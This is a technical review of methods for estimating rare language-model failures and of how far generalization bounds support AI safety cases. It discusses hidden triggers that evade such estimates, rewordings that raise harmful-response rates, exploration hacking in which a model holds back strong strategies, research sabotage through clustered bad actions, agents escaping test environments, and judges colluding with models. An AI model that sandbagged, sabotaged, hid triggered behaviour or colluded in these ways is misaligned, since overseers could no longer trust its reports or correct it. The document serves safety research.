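$$\Pr(s\ge 0)=\prod_{k=1}^{K}\Pr(s\ge L_k\mid s\ge L_{k-1})$$

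The method starts with a population of activations. It discards those with the lowest scores s and replaces them with copies of the others. It then randomly perturbs the copies, keeping their scores above the current threshold, and repeats these steps until the activations produce the target output. If half the population survives each round, taking 30 rounds to reach the target gives an estimated probability of 2⁻³⁰, or about one in a billion.

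The method can change activations by small amounts, whereas the smallest change to a text replaces a whole token. But this requires assuming a distribution of activations. Parulekar and Liu use one with heavier tails than the normal distribution, because the normal distribution typically had about five times the loss in their tuning experiments. They still attribute some severe underestimates to a poor fit in the tails. The method may also find activations that no text could produce.

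They tested splitting on Wu and Hilton's models and distributions, and the ranking depended on α. At α = 1.5, splitting was best on the one-layer and four-layer models and tied with Wu and Hilton's activation method on the two-layer model. At α = 2, the activation method beat splitting because it tends to overestimate. Importance sampling often returned zero for the rarest tokens, so the fitted formula probably contributed to its lead in the original comparison.

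A safety tester may reasonably choose α = 2, since missing a danger is usually worse than a false alarm. But with this choice a method can score well because it overestimates probabilities, and it may not overestimate them on another model. The errors also vary between tokens, with a spread of 0.6 to 3.1 orders of magnitude. Some of the apparent error comes from the reference values, because a token with a probability of 10⁻⁹ appears only about four times in 4.3 billion samples. Parulekar and Liu describe their estimates as diagnostic evidence, not certification, and they have no results for models with more than four layers.

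### Estimates for whole responses

A language model normally chooses its words at random, so the same request may lead to a refusal on most attempts and a harmful answer on a few. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) uses importance sampling to estimate how often a given request produces a harmful answer. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman, Gillman and colleagues, 2026) applies a sampling method from physics to a small model that writes stories. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) instead extrapolates from a few hundred requests to many thousands.

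| | Importance sampling (Angell) | Physics-based sampling (Dorman) | Extrapolation (Jones) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs | 313 fixed harmful requests | One fixed story opening | Model-written requests about 19 dangerous substances |
| What decides that an output counts | A judge model | A readability formula or the text's own probability | Mostly a fixed harmful answer or keyword |
| Check | 10,000 direct samples per request | 4.2 million direct samples | 10,000 to 90,000 further requests |
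| Rarest event the check can cover | About 10⁻⁴ per response | About 2×10⁻⁷ per text | The worst of 90,000 requests |

Angell and colleagues first sampled directly from five models that had been through safety training. When Meta's Llama-3.1-8B always chose the most probable next token, it responded harmfully to 1.6 percent of the requests. With 10,000 randomly sampled responses per request, 74 percent of the requests produced at least one harmful response. For Olmo-3-7B, the figures were 0.3 and 17.9 percent.

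The judge's errors could explain part of this increase. A judge that wrongly flags one harmless response in 10,000 would flag at least one response for about 63 percent of requests even if the model never failed. The figure for Olmo is lower, so this judge is probably more accurate than that, at least on Olmo's responses. Still, an estimate below the judge's false-alarm rate can reflect the judge's errors more than the model's behavior. Angell and colleagues acknowledge that judges make mistakes and that a capable misaligned model might evade them.

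They sample from a version of the model that is more likely to respond harmfully, then weight each harmful response by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under this version. The estimates generally agreed with direct sampling but needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples, so 500 samples were enough to estimate probabilities of around 10⁻⁴.

Comparison with direct sampling is a weak check at probabilities near 10⁻⁴, where ten thousand samples contain one harmful response on average. A single harmful response in that many samples is compatible with any probability between about 2.5×10⁻⁶ and 5.6×10⁻⁴. The comparison also omits requests for which direct sampling found no harmful responses, and these have the rarest failures. One reported estimate is 5×10⁻¹², which is far too low for direct sampling to confirm.

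A low estimate may also apply only to the exact wording of the request. Angell and colleagues had another language model reword each request 25 times without trying to make it more effective. In one case, the estimated probability of a harmful response from Llama-3.1-8B rose from 1.3×10⁻⁷ for the original to 0.28 for the worst rewording. Direct sampling supports this. Across 100 requests, the model gave a harmful response within 100 attempts to 11 percent of the originals and 61 percent of the worst rewordings.

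The physicists studied TinyStories-8M, a model with about 8 million parameters trained on simple children's stories. For this model, text that is hard to read counts as a failure, and a standard formula based on the lengths of words and sentences measures it. Their method repeatedly cuts a story at a random point, has the model write a new ending, and accepts or rejects the result. In the long run, this produces a text x with a probability proportional to

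$$e^{-\lambda\phi(x)}\,p(x)$$

where p(x) is the model's own probability for the text and φ(x) is its readability score. A more negative λ gives a stronger preference for difficult text. The researchers combine samples from many values of λ and correct for the preference, much as in importance sampling.

The method estimated probabilities orders of magnitude smaller than direct sampling did, with about the same number of generated tokens. In the far tail, doubling the run length changed some estimates by nearly 100%, though Dorman and colleagues think these estimates are probably still of the right order of magnitude. They also found a failure that nobody had specified in advance. Many of the worst-scoring texts repeated one syllable dozens of times, and the model assigned them a surprisingly high probability.

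The method requires only the model's responses, so outsiders could use it on closed models. But it works best with a score that changes gradually, such as readability. A judge's yes-or-no verdict doesn't show which harmless responses are closer to being harmful. Dorman and colleagues suggest finding a gradual measure that correlates with the failure, but choosing one requires knowing something about the failure in advance.

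### Failures that the proposal misses

Importance sampling is correct on average if the proposal gives some probability to every output the original model can produce. Angell and colleagues ensure this by mixing some of the original model's predictions into the proposal. This condition is necessary, but even when it holds, a single estimate can be far too low.

Suppose a model has two kinds of harmful response, A with probability 10⁻⁶ and B with probability 10⁻⁵, for a total of 1.1×10⁻⁵. The proposal produces A once in ten responses but B only once in ten million. A run of 1,000 samples contains about 100 examples of A and almost certainly none of B, so the estimate is about 10⁻⁶, eleven times too low. About one run in 10,000 includes B, whose weight of 100 raises the estimate to around 0.1. These rare overestimates make the average over all possible runs exactly right, even though nearly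 every run gives an estimate that is too low.

Nothing in a typical run reveals the mistake. The 100 examples of A have similar weights, so the calculated standard error is small, and repeating the run gives nearly the same result. A proposal that finds one kind of failure and misses another produces a plausible positive estimate, whereas an estimate of zero would at least make it obvious that the search had failed.

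High estimates are more trustworthy than low ones. The estimate is never negative and its mean is the true probability, so by Markov's inequality it exceeds 20 times the true probability at most one time in twenty. An estimate of 10⁻⁴ therefore shows, with 95 percent confidence, that the probability is at least 5×10⁻⁶, provided the judge is right. There is no comparable upper limit on the probability, which a developer would need to show that a model is safe.

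An upper limit on the original model's failure probability requires knowing how much the proposal raises the probability of every failure. If each failure were at least 1,000 times as likely under the proposal as under the original model, 3 million proposal samples without a failure would limit the original failure probability to one in a billion. But this condition must hold even for failures that nobody has seen, and failures caused by a hidden trigger are the most likely to violate it.

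### Extrapolating from a few hundred requests

Jones and colleagues measure how likely ordinary requests are to cause a rare failure, instead of searching for the failures themselves. They call the probability that a request x produces the behavior in question its *elicitation probability*, p(x). A request that produces no harmful answer in one attempt may still have an elicitation probability of one in a thousand. They measure this probability for each request in a small sample and use the results to forecast the highest value in a much larger sample.

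The forecast relies on extreme value theory, the study of the largest values in a sample. Under fairly general conditions, the upper tail of a distribution approaches one of three shapes, and Jones and colleagues assume the one called Gumbel. They give each request a score ψ = −ln(−ln p), which rises with p. If S(ψ) is the fraction of requests with a score above ψ, the Gumbel shape implies that for high scores

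$$\ln S(\psi)\approx a\psi+b$$

They fit this straight line to the ten highest scores in the sample and extend it. If p_n is the elicitation probability that one request in n exceeds, the line implies

$$-\ln p_n = C\,n^{-c}$$

where C and c are positive constants that follow from a and b.

For example, suppose one request in 100 has an elicitation probability above 10⁻⁶, and one in 1,000 has one above 10⁻⁴. Then −ln p_n falls by a third, from 13.8 to 9.2, when n grows from 100 to 1,000. If it keeps falling by a third with each tenfold increase in n, it reaches 4.1 at n = 100,000. The worst of 100,000 requests would then produce the harmful answer about once in 60 attempts.

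In the misuse experiments, a language model wrote requests for information about ten dangerous chemicals and nine biological substances. Most of the experiments computed the probability of one fixed harmful answer, or of a keyword within it, instead of using a judge. This is quick and exact, but a model can give dangerous information in many other words. The researchers made forecasts for two Claude models and their base models from samples of 100 to 1,000 requests and compared them with the highest values in separate sets of 10,000 to 90,000 requests.

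The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the measured value 72 percent of the time. On average they were off by 1.7 orders of magnitude, compared with 2.4 for a simpler method that fits a normal curve to all the scores. If the 72 percent and the 1.7 cover the same forecasts, those outside the factor of ten were off by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. The new method underestimated the value 34 percent of the time, compared with 72 percent for the simpler one. Anthropic's summary of the work, *Forecasting rare language model behaviors*, reports that 86 percent of forecasts from 900 requests to 90,000 were within a factor of ten.

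The researchers also used multiple-choice questions, counting the behavior as having occurred if the model chose a power-seeking or otherwise misaligned action. Their forecasts of the worst question's probability had an average error of 0.05, compared with 0.12 for simpler methods. In another experiment, they used forecasts to decide whether a large or a small model would find more failures for the same computing budget. When the choice mattered, the forecasts were right 79 percent of the time, so they can be useful for such decisions even if they are not accurate enough to certify anything.

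Jones and colleagues acknowledge that the ten highest scores vary from sample to sample and that a small sample may not represent the extreme tail. They also assume that deployment requests come from the same distribution as test requests. Angell and colleagues found that rewording requests changed some elicitation probabilities by more than six orders of magnitude, so even a modest change in how people phrase requests could invalidate a forecast.

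Angell and colleagues make a similar prediction without assuming a shape for the tail. If F(τ) is the fraction of requests with an elicitation probability of at most τ, the chance that at least one of n new requests exceeds τ is 1 − F(τ)ⁿ. They estimate F directly from the evaluation requests. This worked well on the remaining requests from the same collection of rewordings, but without an assumption about the tail, it can't predict a value higher than any in the evaluation sample.

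The assumption is plausible when mild and severe cases have the same cause. For instance, many attempts to get around a model's safety training work to some degree, and the best of many attempts should be somewhat better than the best of a few. Anthropic compares the method to predicting a lake's temperature at depth from measurements near the surface. But in summer the temperature in many lakes drops sharply at a certain depth, and measurements from above that depth would not show the drop.

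A rule such as "behave normally unless X" could produce a break of this kind. If X occurs in one request in ten million, the ten highest scores in a sample of 900 almost certainly come from ordinary requests, so the forecast is the same as for a model without the rule. Checking the forecast on 90,000 more requests would have less than a 1 percent chance of exposing the error.

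## What a safety case would need from a bound

A developer can use either a proven bound or a direct estimate in a safety case. Either number must then support a claim about harm, which requires further premises that no theorem about average loss provides.

### From a theorem to a claim about harm

Suppose a developer argues that an AI agent is safe to deploy because a generalization bound limits its average loss. The theorem has conditions of its own, such as an independent sample and a prior chosen in advance. Even if these hold, the argument needs five more premises:

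1. The loss registers the catastrophe, so that a catastrophic action costs more than a harmless one by a known amount.
2. The labels are right about which actions are catastrophic.
3. The bound covers the model that the developer actually deploys.
4. The bound covers the conditions of deployment, or the developer knows how far they differ from the sample.
5. The certified failure rate, multiplied by the number of actions, gives an acceptable number of failures.

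In the simplest case, the loss is 1 for an action labeled catastrophic and 0 for any other. Let B be the bound on the average loss and η the probability, in the sampled distribution, of a catastrophic action with the label "safe". Let r be the largest density ratio between deployment and sample, and N the number of actions. Then

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{number of catastrophes}]\;\le\;N\,r\,(B+\eta)$$

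A bound of 10⁻⁴ on the probability of catastrophe per action allows 100,000 catastrophes over a billion actions, even with perfect labels and no distribution shift. The true number could be zero, but the theorem can't establish that.

Accurate labels matter just as much. If the agent attempts something catastrophic once in a million actions and reviewers miss 1 percent of these attempts, η is 10⁻⁸, which allows ten catastrophes in a billion actions even if B is zero.

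### Two published bounds against the premises

The table applies the premises to the token-level bound for LLaMA2-7B (4.28 bits) and to the best judge certificate on BeaverTails (an error rate of 16.9 percent).

| Premise | Pretraining bound | Judge bound |
|---|---|---|
| The loss registers the catastrophe | No | Yes, but as one error among many |
| The labels are right | Yes, about what people wrote | Assumed |
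| The bound covers the deployed model | Only if the developer deploys the rounded weights | Yes for the judge, no for the model it checks |
| The bound covers deployment conditions | No | Only while nothing changes |
| The rate is acceptable | There is no failure rate | Not for catastrophes |

The pretraining bound satisfies the premise about labels because each label is the next token in the text. But that token shows what somebody wrote, not whether an action was safe, so satisfying the premise doesn't support the safety argument.

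The judge bound comes closer to what a safety case needs because the errors it counts include harmful responses that get past the judge. The certified error rate therefore also limits how often this happens. At 16.9 percent, it allows up to 169,000 such misses in a million responses. If the chat model produces harmful responses less than 16.9 percent of the time, the certificate doesn't tighten the limit, because the judge can't miss more harmful responses than the model produces.

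The premise about deployment conditions is more fragile. Lamb and colleagues assume a fixed distribution of prompts, but a judge that blocks responses may itself change that distribution, since people whose requests fail often rephrase them. A sample collected before the judge was in use would not include these rephrased prompts in the right proportion.

### Low stakes and high stakes

Whether 100,000 failures are acceptable depends on how much harm each one does. If each costs ten dollars to fix, the total is a million dollars, or a tenth of a cent for each of the billion actions, which many businesses would accept. If one failure could kill thousands of people, the same rate is unacceptable.

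Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, built a research problem around this distinction. *Low-stakes alignment* (Christiano, 2021) defines a situation as low-stakes if no small number of decisions makes much difference. Only average behavior matters, over periods much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain the system. The definition excludes any situation where a system could quickly corrupt its own training or seize resources from people.

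The formal version considers T decisions in a row. Let U_t(y) be the expected total utility if the system outputs y at step t and an aligned model makes all later decisions. Write y_t for the system's actual output and y_t* for the aligned model's. Since U_t assumes that everything after step t goes well, the system's total shortfall splits into the costs of single decisions:

$$\text{shortfall}=\sum_{t}\big[U_t(y_t^*)-U_t(y_t)\big]$$

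A *regret bound* limits how far the system's total performance over T steps can fall short of a better model's over the same period. The goal is to keep this shortfall within a constant times ρk√T, where ρ is the largest loss that any one decision can cause and k is the number of steps before the system can learn from that decision.

Suppose ρ is ten dollars, k is 100 and the constant is 1. Over a million decisions, the shortfall is at most a million dollars, or one dollar per decision. Over 100 million decisions, it is at most ten million dollars, or ten cents per decision. The system may do badly whenever its inputs change, but it then trains on the new inputs and recovers. Nobody has to predict the distribution shift if the mistakes made before the system recovers cost little, so low stakes make the shift tolerable.

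The same formula is useless when the stakes are high. If one decision could destroy everything of value, ρ equals the total value at stake, so the bound would hold even if the system destroyed everything of value on the first step.

Regret bounds of this kind have been proved for convex losses, which have no local minima other than the global one, but the losses of neural networks aren't convex. Christiano expects something similar to hold for neural networks, at least relative to the best model that training can find, but his argument is heuristic. The proof also assumes that someone can compute the utilities exactly, although a decision's consequences may take years to appear.

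Low-stakes settings can also be unsafe. Christiano points out that in a world with so many safeguards that every big change took thousands of small steps, things could still get worse if people couldn't understand the steps. An average-case guarantee would not prevent this, because the damage would never show up in the loss.

#### When one failure is too many

Christiano described the high-stakes case earlier. *Learning with catastrophes* (2016) defines a catastrophe as an event so bad that we are not willing to let it happen even once. Christiano therefore measures the probability of a catastrophe separately from the reward if none occurs. Combining them into one average would let good performance on ordinary tasks make up for a disaster.

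During training, an *oracle* judges whether a record of observations and actions is catastrophic, but there is no time to consult it once the system is acting. The oracle could be a person, or a team of people and AI systems if the model is too capable for people to judge alone. It can also assess invented situations, so training can start before the system acts in the real world.

With unlimited calls to the oracle, developers could search every possible environment before each real task for one in which the system does something catastrophic, add it to the training data with a penalty, and repeat until the search finds nothing. Christiano argues that this process ends if the system learns competently. But the search is infeasible because the number of possible environments grows exponentially. A second model could feasibly look for failures instead, but safety would then depend on that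 model finding any catastrophic failure that real-world conditions could cause. Christiano doubts this can work on its own.

This approach assumes that some policy avoids catastrophe in every environment, instead of assuming, as every generalization bound must, that deployment resembles a sample. A commenter objected that the assumption can't be true if the oracle looks only at outcomes, since an environment could produce a terrible outcome whatever the system did. The oracle therefore has to judge the decision, which requires knowing which decisions were bad at the time.

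A later post, *Online Learning 2*, works out conditions under which a system can learn to avoid catastrophes, and acknowledges that they are hard to meet. One condition is a separate training phase in which failures do no harm. This condition fails if the system can escape its training simulation. Because agents escaped test environments in incidents in 2026, a developer would have to give evidence that the condition holds.

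### A safety case based on debate

The fullest attempt to use an error rate in a safety case, *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025), covers only a low-stakes setting. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues consider an agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage the research, for instance by faking results. The agent works in an offline data center for about 12 hours, on a task that would take people one to two weeks. It sends out a paper, and the developers then reset the data center.

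People may not be able to tell whether the paper is right, so the developers train the agent through debate. One copy of the model defends an answer by breaking it into smaller claims, and another estimates how probable each claim is. A model that imitates human judgment decides which copy did better. If the rules are right and both copies play as well as they can, neither can gain by being dishonest.

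The argument has four main claims. Training has brought both debaters close to their best strategies. With those strategies, the agent makes mistakes in at most a fraction ε′ of cases. In deployment, further training keeps the error rate below a slightly higher limit, ε. And errors at that rate can't cause unacceptable harm.

Unlike the pretraining bound, ε limits mistakes in the agent's own answers and actions, so it is the right kind of quantity for a safety case. But no generalization bound can yet give a value for it. A bound could extend an error rate measured on training questions to new questions of the same kind, but measuring that rate requires knowing which training answers were wrong, and debate is used because people often don't know.

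Buhl and colleagues argue indirectly that the labels are right. They imagine an impossibly long debate that considers every argument and counterargument, and assume that it would nearly always reach the truth. They then want a proof that the short debate gives the same answer. This approach can fail if an argument contains a flaw that neither debater can find with realistic computing power, if human judges share a bias, or if small changes in the estimated probabilities change the outcome. Most of the argument in this safety case therefore supports the premise that the labels are right.

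#### Exploration and continued training

A model might also avoid high-reward strategies to keep training from reinforcing them, which researchers call *exploration hacking*. For example, a debater might never use a certain strong counterargument. Training would then appear to have finished even though neither debater was playing as well as it could.

The safety case therefore requires an exploration guarantee, which is evidence that the model isn't passing up large rewards. One proposed test holds the first debater fixed and keeps training its opponent. If the first debater then loses little reward, that is evidence that it wasn't holding back. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows how to get a robust guarantee and call this a major gap.

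They consider exploration hacking the main way training could stop at the wrong point, but describe this as mostly a hunch. Training could also get stuck at a poor solution for ordinary reasons, and they suggest learning theory might provide evidence against that. A compression bound wouldn't provide this evidence, because it doesn't address which solution training reaches.

The claim about deployment relies on continued training. Every answer and action goes through debate, and the developers retrain the model every k steps. The model's weights therefore keep changing, and a certificate for one set of weights would soon be out of date. A regret bound doesn't have this problem because it covers the whole sequence of models. With an imperfect training signal, it becomes

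$$O\big(\rho k\sqrt{T}+\rho\,\varepsilon' T\big)$$

The second term grows in proportion to T, so its average per decision does not shrink as training continues. If a decision can cost ten dollars and ε′ is one in 1,000, the loss from a faulty signal is about one cent per decision, which is acceptable when the stakes are low.

#### How many bad actions a sabotage takes

The last claim depends on Z, the smallest number of bad actions the agent would need to sabotage the research. Buhl and colleagues treat each error as if a competent adversary had chosen it. They then propose calculating the expected number of bad actions in one run and comparing it with Z, a step they call straightforward.

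Besides a bound on the expected number of errors, a safety case needs an assumption about how errors cluster. Suppose a run has 10,000 actions, the error rate ε is one in 1,000, and sabotage takes 30 bad actions. The agent makes ten errors per run on average. If errors are independent, the chance of 30 or more in a run is about one in 4 million. But an agent that takes 30 bad actions in one run out of three and none in the others has the same error rate. Without an assumption about clustering, ε guarantees only that the chance of sabotage is at most one in three.

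An agent trying to sabotage research would have a reason to cluster its errors. The reset after every run is meant to stop bad actions from accumulating across runs, but it doesn't prevent clustering within one. Continued training might prevent it, if debate catches the early errors and the developers retrain before the run ends. The retraining interval k would then have to be shorter than the time the agent takes to commit 30 bad actions.

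Further training may also make the agent more capable, so it could carry out sabotage in fewer actions than the developers estimated. Buhl and colleagues list this among the objections a real safety case would have to answer.

The safety case sketch does not present its overall argument as strong with current techniques. In high-stakes settings, two of its four claims fail. A single bad action can cause unacceptable harm, so a small error rate is no longer enough, and the developers can't wait for a mistake before correcting it. One idea is to generate many candidate actions and apply something like the training process to them before the agent carries any of them out. A method for finding the contexts in which a model would misbehave, which exploration guarantees may require anyway, could also help with distribution shift. The sketch may be most useful for early systems that do safety research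 under tight restrictions, where low stakes are at least plausible.

### What safety engineers object to

Engineers in aviation and nuclear power have written safety cases for decades, and some of them think AI researchers use the term without following the method. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) object mainly to safety arguments that begin only when the model is finished. In their field, a safety case starts with the design and continues until the system goes out of service. An aircraft is safe to fly because of engineering decisions made throughout its development, and test flights are only part of the evidence.

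A generalization bound is evidence about a finished model, not about whether its developers identified the right dangers or did anything about them. Feakins and colleagues recommend that engineers first list hazardous events, then try to eliminate each one, and reduce the probability or severity of any they can't eliminate. Someone with the authority then accepts the remaining risk or pays for more work. Feakins and colleagues warn that without this process, a safety case can become "paper safety", a document that merely confirms a decision already made.

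Their definition of risk combines the probability of harm with its severity, and a bound can help estimate at most the probability. It also can't determine how many failures are acceptable, which someone accountable for the decision must judge. That judgment is implicit in the word "acceptable" in the five premises above.

The objection applies less to the debate sketch than to safety cases that rest on tests, because the sketch's central evidence is a training method. Feakins and colleagues cite the sketch in an example of their own, which argues that a model will not cause a catastrophe by helping to make weapons or by deceiving its developers. The example lists controls during development, at deployment and afterwards. The evidence for many of these controls is a result such as an "X%" reduction in harmful outputs, but Feakins and colleagues don't say how large X has to be.

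Careful development is probably worth more than another test, but it doesn't give a failure rate. Littlewood and Strigini's doubts about relying on experience with a development method apply even more to language models, because engineers understand them far less well than aircraft software. Feakins and colleagues expect many quantitative methods from safety engineering to be hard to apply to frontier AI. They show what an argument from a bound leaves out, but they don't provide another way to establish very low probabilities, which is the hard part for catastrophic risks.

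### A bound as one layer among several

Someone who works on bounds could reply that this asks too much, since no single piece of evidence shows that an aircraft is safe either. A bound might still tell us something about how a model learns, or serve as one safeguard among several. Buhl and colleagues take this view of their own argument, which they would combine with behavioral tests and studies of the model's internals. They suggest that independent arguments might together make a decent safety case even if each has flaws.

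A bound can rule out some explanations of good performance, such as pure memorization. Buhl and colleagues go further and suggest that a theorem limiting the error rate should make us more confident that the model isn't badly misaligned. For example, human judges may make fewer mistakes about severe errors, so the remaining errors would be mostly harmless.

That is plausible for accidental errors, but a model with the added rule "behave normally unless X" would get nearly the same certificate as a model without the rule.

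Layers offer more, at least on paper. Suppose a filter misses one harmful action in 1,000 and a certified judge also misses one in 1,000. If their misses are independent, both fail on one harmful action in a million. In general, for miss rates a and b and a correlation φ between the two kinds of miss,

$$\Pr(\text{both miss})=ab+\varphi\sqrt{a(1-a)\,b(1-b)}$$

With φ = 0.01, a correlation that would look negligible in most studies, the rate is 11 in a million rather than one in a million. With φ = 1, the second layer adds nothing and the rate is one in 1,000. The two certificates are the same in all three cases because each covers only one layer.

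There are good reasons to expect the layers' failures to be correlated. A judge and the model it checks may have learned from much the same text, and people with the same blind spots may have labeled the data for both. An attacker who tries prompts until one works will end up with a prompt that gets past every layer. In the debate sketch, Buhl and colleagues worry that the model imitating human judges might collude with the model being trained.

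A developer can avoid assuming independence by testing the judge only on harmful actions that the filter has missed. The two miss rates then multiply by the definition of conditional probability. But certifying that the judge misses at most one in 1,000 of these actions requires testing it on about 3,000 of them without a miss, and finding 3,000 takes about 3 million harmful actions. Testing both layers together to the same standard also takes 3 million. The developer saves effort only by producing the filter's misses deliberately, and must then argue that they resemble those that would occur in use.

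Layers that work in different ways are more promising. Keeping a data center off the internet doesn't require recognizing harmful actions, so it can still contain one that a judge misses. But both layers can fail for the same reason, such as a misconfigured test environment or an agent capable enough to defeat both.

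## Theoretical work aimed at the missing premises

Separate safeguards might fail together, since nobody knows how each one behaves on inputs unlike those in its tests. Several groups of theorists are working on this gap, mostly on two of the five premises a safety case needs: that the guarantee covers the conditions of deployment, and that the certified failure rate is low enough. Their work does little to show that anyone has labeled catastrophes correctly.

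### Which solution training selects

Many models fit the same data, and a short description doesn't show whether training produces one with a dangerous exception. The mathematician Sumio Watanabe's *singular learning theory* addresses this question for an idealized learner that starts with a prior over weights and updates it by Bayes' rule.

Let L_n(w) be the average log loss, in nats, of weights w on n examples, and let φ(w) be the prior density. After the update, the probability of a region U of possible weights is proportional to the integral below. The negative logarithm of that integral is the region's *free energy*:

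$$F_n(U)=-\ln\int_U\varphi(w)\,e^{-nL_n(w)}\,dw\;\approx\;nL_n(w_U)+\lambda_U\ln n$$

Here w_U is the best set of weights in the region. The approximation holds for large n, and the learner favors the region with the lowest free energy.

The *learning coefficient* λ measures how quickly the volume of weights whose loss is within ε of the minimum shrinks as ε decreases. This volume is roughly proportional to ε^λ. If the loss is w² for a single weight w, these weights lie between −√ε and √ε, so λ = 1/2. If the loss is w⁴, it is flatter near its minimum and λ = 1/4. A loss that is quadratic in every direction around its minimum in d dimensions has λ = d/2, but neural networks have many directions in which the loss doesn't change, so their λ can be far smaller.

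Hoogland (2025), in *Singular Learning Theory and AI Safety*, describes a dead neuron, one whose input is negative for every example. It always outputs zero, so its outgoing weights can take any value without changing the loss, and they don't add to λ. He compares λ to the length of the program a network has learned.

Suppose region V's loss is 0.0001 nats per example lower than region U's, but its λ is 50 higher. The learner stays in the simpler region U until n × 0.0001 exceeds 50 ln n, at about 8 million examples, and then switches to V.

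The theory's strongest result concerns new data from the training distribution. When the number of training examples n is large, the idealized learner's expected loss on such data exceeds the best possible loss by λ/n. With a λ of one million and a billion examples, the excess is 0.001 nats. This is the actual value, not an upper limit like a compression bound. Hoogland describes generalization within the training distribution as "solved" for such learners, subject to some technical conditions.

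#### Does a low λ exclude an exception?

A neuron could be inactive on every training input and still activate under a rare condition X. The training loss doesn't depend on its outgoing weights, so λ is the same whether those weights produce a refusal or a catastrophe. More data from the same source doesn't make the harmful version less likely. Its probability depends on the share of the available volume that produces harm under X. That share may be tiny, since a competent harmful action probably requires many weights to have the right combination of values, but nobody has calculated it.

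A preference for simplicity can work against safety, because the safe behavior may be more complex. Suppose a model needs a special rule to avoid a failure that occurs in one example in a billion and adds 10 nats of loss each time. The rule lowers the average loss by 10⁻⁸ nats. If it also raises λ by 1, the preference for simplicity favors leaving it out until the learner has seen about 2 billion examples.

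#### How data shapes what a model learns

Hoogland argues that training data determine a model's internal structures, which in turn determine its behavior in deployment. To study this, he asks how a property of the model would respond to a small change in the training data. If the change turns the loss L into L + hΔL, the average of a property g over the learner's distribution of weights changes at the rate

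$$\left.\frac{d}{dh}\,\mathbb{E}[g]\right|_{h=0}=-n\,\mathrm{Cov}(g,\Delta L)$$

He calls this rate a *susceptibility*. In a small language model, susceptibilities separated the attention heads that help continue repeated patterns from the other heads, without anyone labeling the heads first. In an image classifier, they recovered groups such as birds, snakes and aquatic mammals. The theory therefore captures some of how trained networks are organized.

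Hoogland suggests that adding higher-order terms might extend the method from small distribution shifts to large ones. This seems least likely to work for rare triggers. If the data contain no examples of a trigger, the learner's distribution includes models that respond to it in very different ways, and adding a single example can reverse which of them are more probable. A linear approximation is then useless after about one example.

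Critics object to the theory on more basic grounds. Joar Skalse argued in *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory* (2023) that a result about unlimited data can't explain why networks generalize from limited data. He also argued that a solution with a low λ need not be simple in a sense that makes it generalize, since that depends on how the architecture turns weights into functions. And developers train networks by gradient descent, not by Bayes' rule. Hoogland acknowledges this last gap and responds by deriving predictions for the idealized learner, then testing them on networks trained in the usual way. This is a reasonable way to do science, but a safety case needs a guarantee for one particular network, and the tests have not yet produced such a guarantee.

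#### Which functions transformers generalize on

*A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers* (Lintilhac and Shaikh, 2026) approaches the selection problem through PAC-Bayes theory. It considers functions of T bits, all of which can be written as weighted sums of parity terms. Each term depends only on whether a certain group of bits contains an even number of ones. The function's degree D is the size of the largest group, and its sparsity ω is the number of terms.

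They build by hand a small transformer that computes the function exactly, and calculate two things about it: the size of its weights, and its sharpness, which is how quickly the loss rises when the weights move. They then assume that training finds a transformer with zero training loss that is no worse than theirs on either measure. With m examples, the average loss of the trained transformer, after adding random noise of size σ to its weights, is at most

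$$\sigma^2\big(O(\omega D^3)+P\big)+2\sqrt{\frac{\Sigma^2}{2m}\left(\frac{O(D^3+\omega D\log^2T)}{2\sigma^2}+\ln\frac1\delta\right)}$$

P corrects for how sharpness changes as the weights move, and Σ measures the spread of the losses. The bound is tighter for functions with few terms and small groups, which fits other evidence that transformers learn such functions most easily.

For 20 bits, ten terms and groups of two, the bound is non-vacuous with 8,192 examples if P is measured on the hand-built transformer. If P is derived instead, the bound needs about 2 billion examples, although only about a million different 20-bit inputs exist.

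The obvious objection to the assumption about what training finds is that a learner minimizing a weighted sum of size and sharpness could accept more of one to get less of the other. Lintilhac and Shaikh acknowledge this, but reply that their construction is far from optimal on both measures and that the transformers they trained were better on both by about two orders of magnitude.

Their measure assigns narrow exceptions much higher complexity than description length does. A rule triggered by one exact setting of 20 bits takes only about 20 bits to describe, but writing it as a sum of parity terms takes over a million terms, including one that involves all 20 bits. If training avoids functions that are complex in this sense, it may also avoid narrow triggers, although the theorem bounds only average loss.

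### Guarantees from a model's internals

Another way to cover inputs missing from the sample is to reason from the model's weights. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) did this for a simple task in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*. They trained small transformers with one attention layer to output the largest of k numbers. With four numbers between 0 and 63, there are about 16.8 million possible inputs, so one could prove how accurate the model is by running it on all of them.

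A shorter proof uses an explanation of how the model works. The transformer attends most to the largest number and copies it to the output. For each possible largest number, one can calculate how much attention the smaller numbers could attract in the worst case, and how far they could push the output toward a wrong answer. If the correct answer still scores highest, this proves the model correct on every sequence with that largest number, without running each one.

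Gross and colleagues tried 102 proof strategies on 151 transformers. Shorter proofs generally gave weaker bounds, but proofs that followed the model's mechanism more faithfully gave tighter ones. The proofs cover every possible input, so they require no assumption that future inputs resemble a sample.

The main obstacle is noise in the weights. A real weight matrix only approximates the mechanism in the explanation, and a proof has to assume that the remaining errors combine in the worst possible way. These errors compound as they pass through the model. Checking every input instead is infeasible for language models, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10^4,699 different texts of 1,000 tokens.

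#### Estimates without samples

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that works on AI alignment theory, deals with noise by not requiring proof. Its researchers assume that parts of a calculation are unrelated unless they find a reason to think otherwise. They call the results *mechanistic estimates* because they calculate them from the weights without running the model.

For example, suppose a single neuron's input is normally distributed with mean zero and standard deviation s, and the neuron outputs its input if positive and zero otherwise. Its average output is s/√(2π), or about 0.4s. Estimating that average to within about 1 percent would take around 21,000 random samples.

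*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) extends this to whole networks. A multilayer perceptron (MLP) is a network of fully connected layers without attention. The paper estimates the average output of an MLP with fixed, randomly drawn weights when the inputs are normally distributed.

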